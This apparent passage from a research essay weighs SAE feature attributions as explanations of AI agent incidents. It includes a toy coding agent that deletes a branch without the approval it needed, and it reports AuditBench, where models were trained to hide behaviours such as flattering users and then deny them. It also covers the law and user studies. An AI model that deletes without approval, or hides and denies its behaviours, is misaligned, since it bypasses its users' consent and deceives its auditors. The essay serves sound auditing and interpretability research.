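| Removing it had this effect in many replays, and removing matched random features rarely did | "changed the action across replays and against controls" |

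If removing a feature changes the agent's preference but not its choice, the engineer should report how much the preference changed. If removing the feature alone does not change the action, the engineer should say so without concluding that the feature played no role, because another cause may have been enough to produce the same action.

No row in the table supports writing "the agent knew" or "the agent wanted". Those claims depend on what the feature represents as well as its effect, so they also need evidence about the feature's label.

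### Two records of the same deletion

The toy coding agent can illustrate the difference between a careful record and a misleading one. The original example had no reconstruction error. Suppose that the error now adds 0.3 to the preference for deleting the branch, which raises it from 1.5 to 1.8. A careful record might read as follows:

> At step 6, the agent deleted a branch instead of asking the user. Its preference for deleting, measured as a difference in log-probability, was 1.8. Integrated gradients, moving all features together from zero, gave scores of +1.0 for "user asked for a cleanup", +1.0 for "branch looks stale", −0.5 for "deletion needs approval" and +0.3 for the reconstruction error. Removing either of the first two features alone left the preference at 1.8, but removing both lowered it to −0.2 and the agent asked, so either one was enough for the deletion. Removing only the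 third raised the preference from 1.8 to 2.3. The error's score of +0.3 and the cause of the features' activation remain unexplained. The tests covered one context and one SAE, with no replays or random controls. Resetting the first two features to their averages instead of zero left the preference at 1.8. The third feature responds to any mention of approval, so its score does not show that the agent knew the rule.

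An engineer could also use the same data to write this:

> The agent deleted the branch because it looked stale (1). It knew that deletion needed approval but went ahead anyway (2). Our features account for the whole decision (3), and ablation confirmed the cause (4). Suppressing the stale-branch feature will prevent further deletions (5).

The second record is shorter and more convincing, but every claim in it has a fault:

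1. The cleanup request had the same score as the stale branch, and removing the stale-branch feature alone changed nothing.
2. The feature responds to any mention of approval. Its negative score shows only that it made deletion less likely.
3. The reconstruction error contributed 0.3 of the 1.8.
4. The action changed only when the engineer removed both features, and only with zero as the reference.
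5. The engineer's own test contradicts this, because the agent still deleted the branch without the feature.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation of a decision. Raza and colleagues note that its rules for high-risk systems cover logging, human oversight and monitoring after release. These duties will start to apply in December 2027. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". A developer could probably meet this requirement by explaining what information and rules the system used, without describing its features.

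California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. The reports have to describe the incident, but neither law requires an explanation based on the model's activations.

According to the *Singapore Consensus*, a Chinese framework refers more directly to the inside of AI systems, calling for constant improvement in the explainability of their "internal structure" and "reasoning logic", among other things. But this is a general goal and doesn't require developers to explain particular actions in this way.

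### Whether such explanations help people

The most direct test would be whether engineers fix more problems with an explanation than without one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the difference debugging utility:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

If 12 of 20 engineers repaired an agent with feature attributions and 9 of 20 did so without them, the utility would be 0.15. No published controlled study seems to have measured this utility for engineers debugging agents, so the available evidence comes from related tasks.

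The closest human study concerns agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's behaviour changed as it learned the game. They fed transcripts of its games to another model, Gemma 3, and recorded which SAE features became active, so the features describe the text of the games, not what the playing model computed. A language model grouped related features into hypotheses, such as that the agent increasingly spoke like an emperor. For comparison, other language models summarised the transcripts and proposed hypotheses directly.

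In the first study, three developers of the game environment judged whether each of 54 hypotheses was worth exploring. In the second, 32 volunteers read pairs of excerpts and guessed which came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to help them. The researchers also gave language models a similar test.

| Source of the hypotheses | Developers' average helpfulness rating | Share that significantly helped language models | Number that improved volunteers' accuracy |
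|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE features | 0.85 | 90% | 7 of 12 |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 45% | Not tested |
| Summaries by language models | 0.90 | 21% | 1 of 6 |

The developers gave their highest ratings to the hypotheses that helped least. Some hypotheses based on SAE features also made the volunteers perform worse. The effects ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28. The largest loss came from a hypothesis about foreign languages, and several of the excerpt pairs in that test contained no foreign language. Yan and colleagues conclude that seemingly helpful features "may be harmful to human understanding". The individual figures are very noisy because each hypothesis had only about 15 responses, but the study gives good reason not to judge explanations by how helpful they look.

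Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve an agent. They added ten of them to the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose by 14.2%. They describe ten games per condition and report a p-value of 0.006, but the published averages and spreads give this value only with 20 games per condition. With ten games, the p-value would be about 0.05, so the evidence may be weaker than reported.

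AI investigators can stand in for engineers in larger experiments. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny them. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue. SAE features helped little with any type of target.

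Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up relevant evidence without helping the investigator. In some cases the investigator rarely used the tool, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Human engineers might have the same problems with a long list of features. But the SAE tool listed features that were active on general questions, while tested scores for one known action are more focused evidence and might help more.

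Studies of people debugging language-model agents have mostly tested better ways to display traces. In *AgentStepper* (2026), people using an interactive debugger scored a median of 67% on questions about what an agent had done, compared with 64% for the control group. Only five people used the debugger in the bug-finding part of the study. The eight participants in *XAgen* (2025) rated a flowchart-style tool above ordinary logs, but the paper reports ratings rather than a count of repairs. Neither study tested feature-based explanations.

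Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a more direct test for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They would break each agent on purpose, for example by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high. An AI coding agent would then try to repair it using one explanation method, and the method would be scored by how well the repaired agent performs. A control without any explanation would show how much the method helped. They have published the design but no results.

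Rachum and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which explanations raised the share of non-experts who identified a flaw in a Space Invaders agent from 57% to 90%. Those explanations showed altered game states, which are much easier to understand than a list of features.

A similar experiment on feature attributions should include a group that receives scores with shuffled labels. If engineers trust the shuffled scores as much as the real ones, the format is making them confident without helping them understand.

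### Whether to keep attributions on file

One reason to save attributions is that engineers may be unable to compute them later if the developer retires the model or replaces its SAE. But saved scores cover only the alternative and the reference values chosen at the time. Keeping the model, the SAE and the exact context is safer, because engineers can then ask a different question later. If the developer can't keep all three, saved scores with a full description of how they were computed are better than nothing.

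Attributions on file could also reveal a cause that several incidents share. If the same feature made an agent less likely to ask for permission in five separate cases, that feature would be a good candidate for an intervention, and nobody would have needed to suspect it in advance. Tatsat and Shater's high rating for the audit utility of SAE probes reflects a similar hope, which is still untested.

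The most serious objection is that a list of scores can create false confidence. Stricter wording and a section on failed tests should help, but the Diplomacy study suggests that even experts struggle to tell which explanations will be useful, so engineers should probably put untested scores in a technical appendix rather than in the summary that managers read.

The effort required is a weaker objection if developers compute attributions only for incidents. Scoring one decision takes little computing, and most of the work goes into interventions and label checks. Ordinary logging is fast enough to do for every action. Nian and colleagues report that checking each tool call and signing a record of it with their software added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model's response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. They tested their own software and haven't yet demonstrated a complete audit.

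Some researchers argue that a record made afterwards comes too late. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent that pauses at important steps so that users can question or correct it. In a 16-person study, users caught errors that the researchers believe a later review would have missed. This is a good reason to involve people earlier in work they know well. But nobody can supervise every step of an agent that runs overnight, and engineers will still need to investigate the errors that users miss.

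The final objection is that the explanation depends on one SAE. Engineers can partly answer it by saving the feature's direction and checking the conclusion against a second SAE, but neither step reveals a cause that both SAEs miss.
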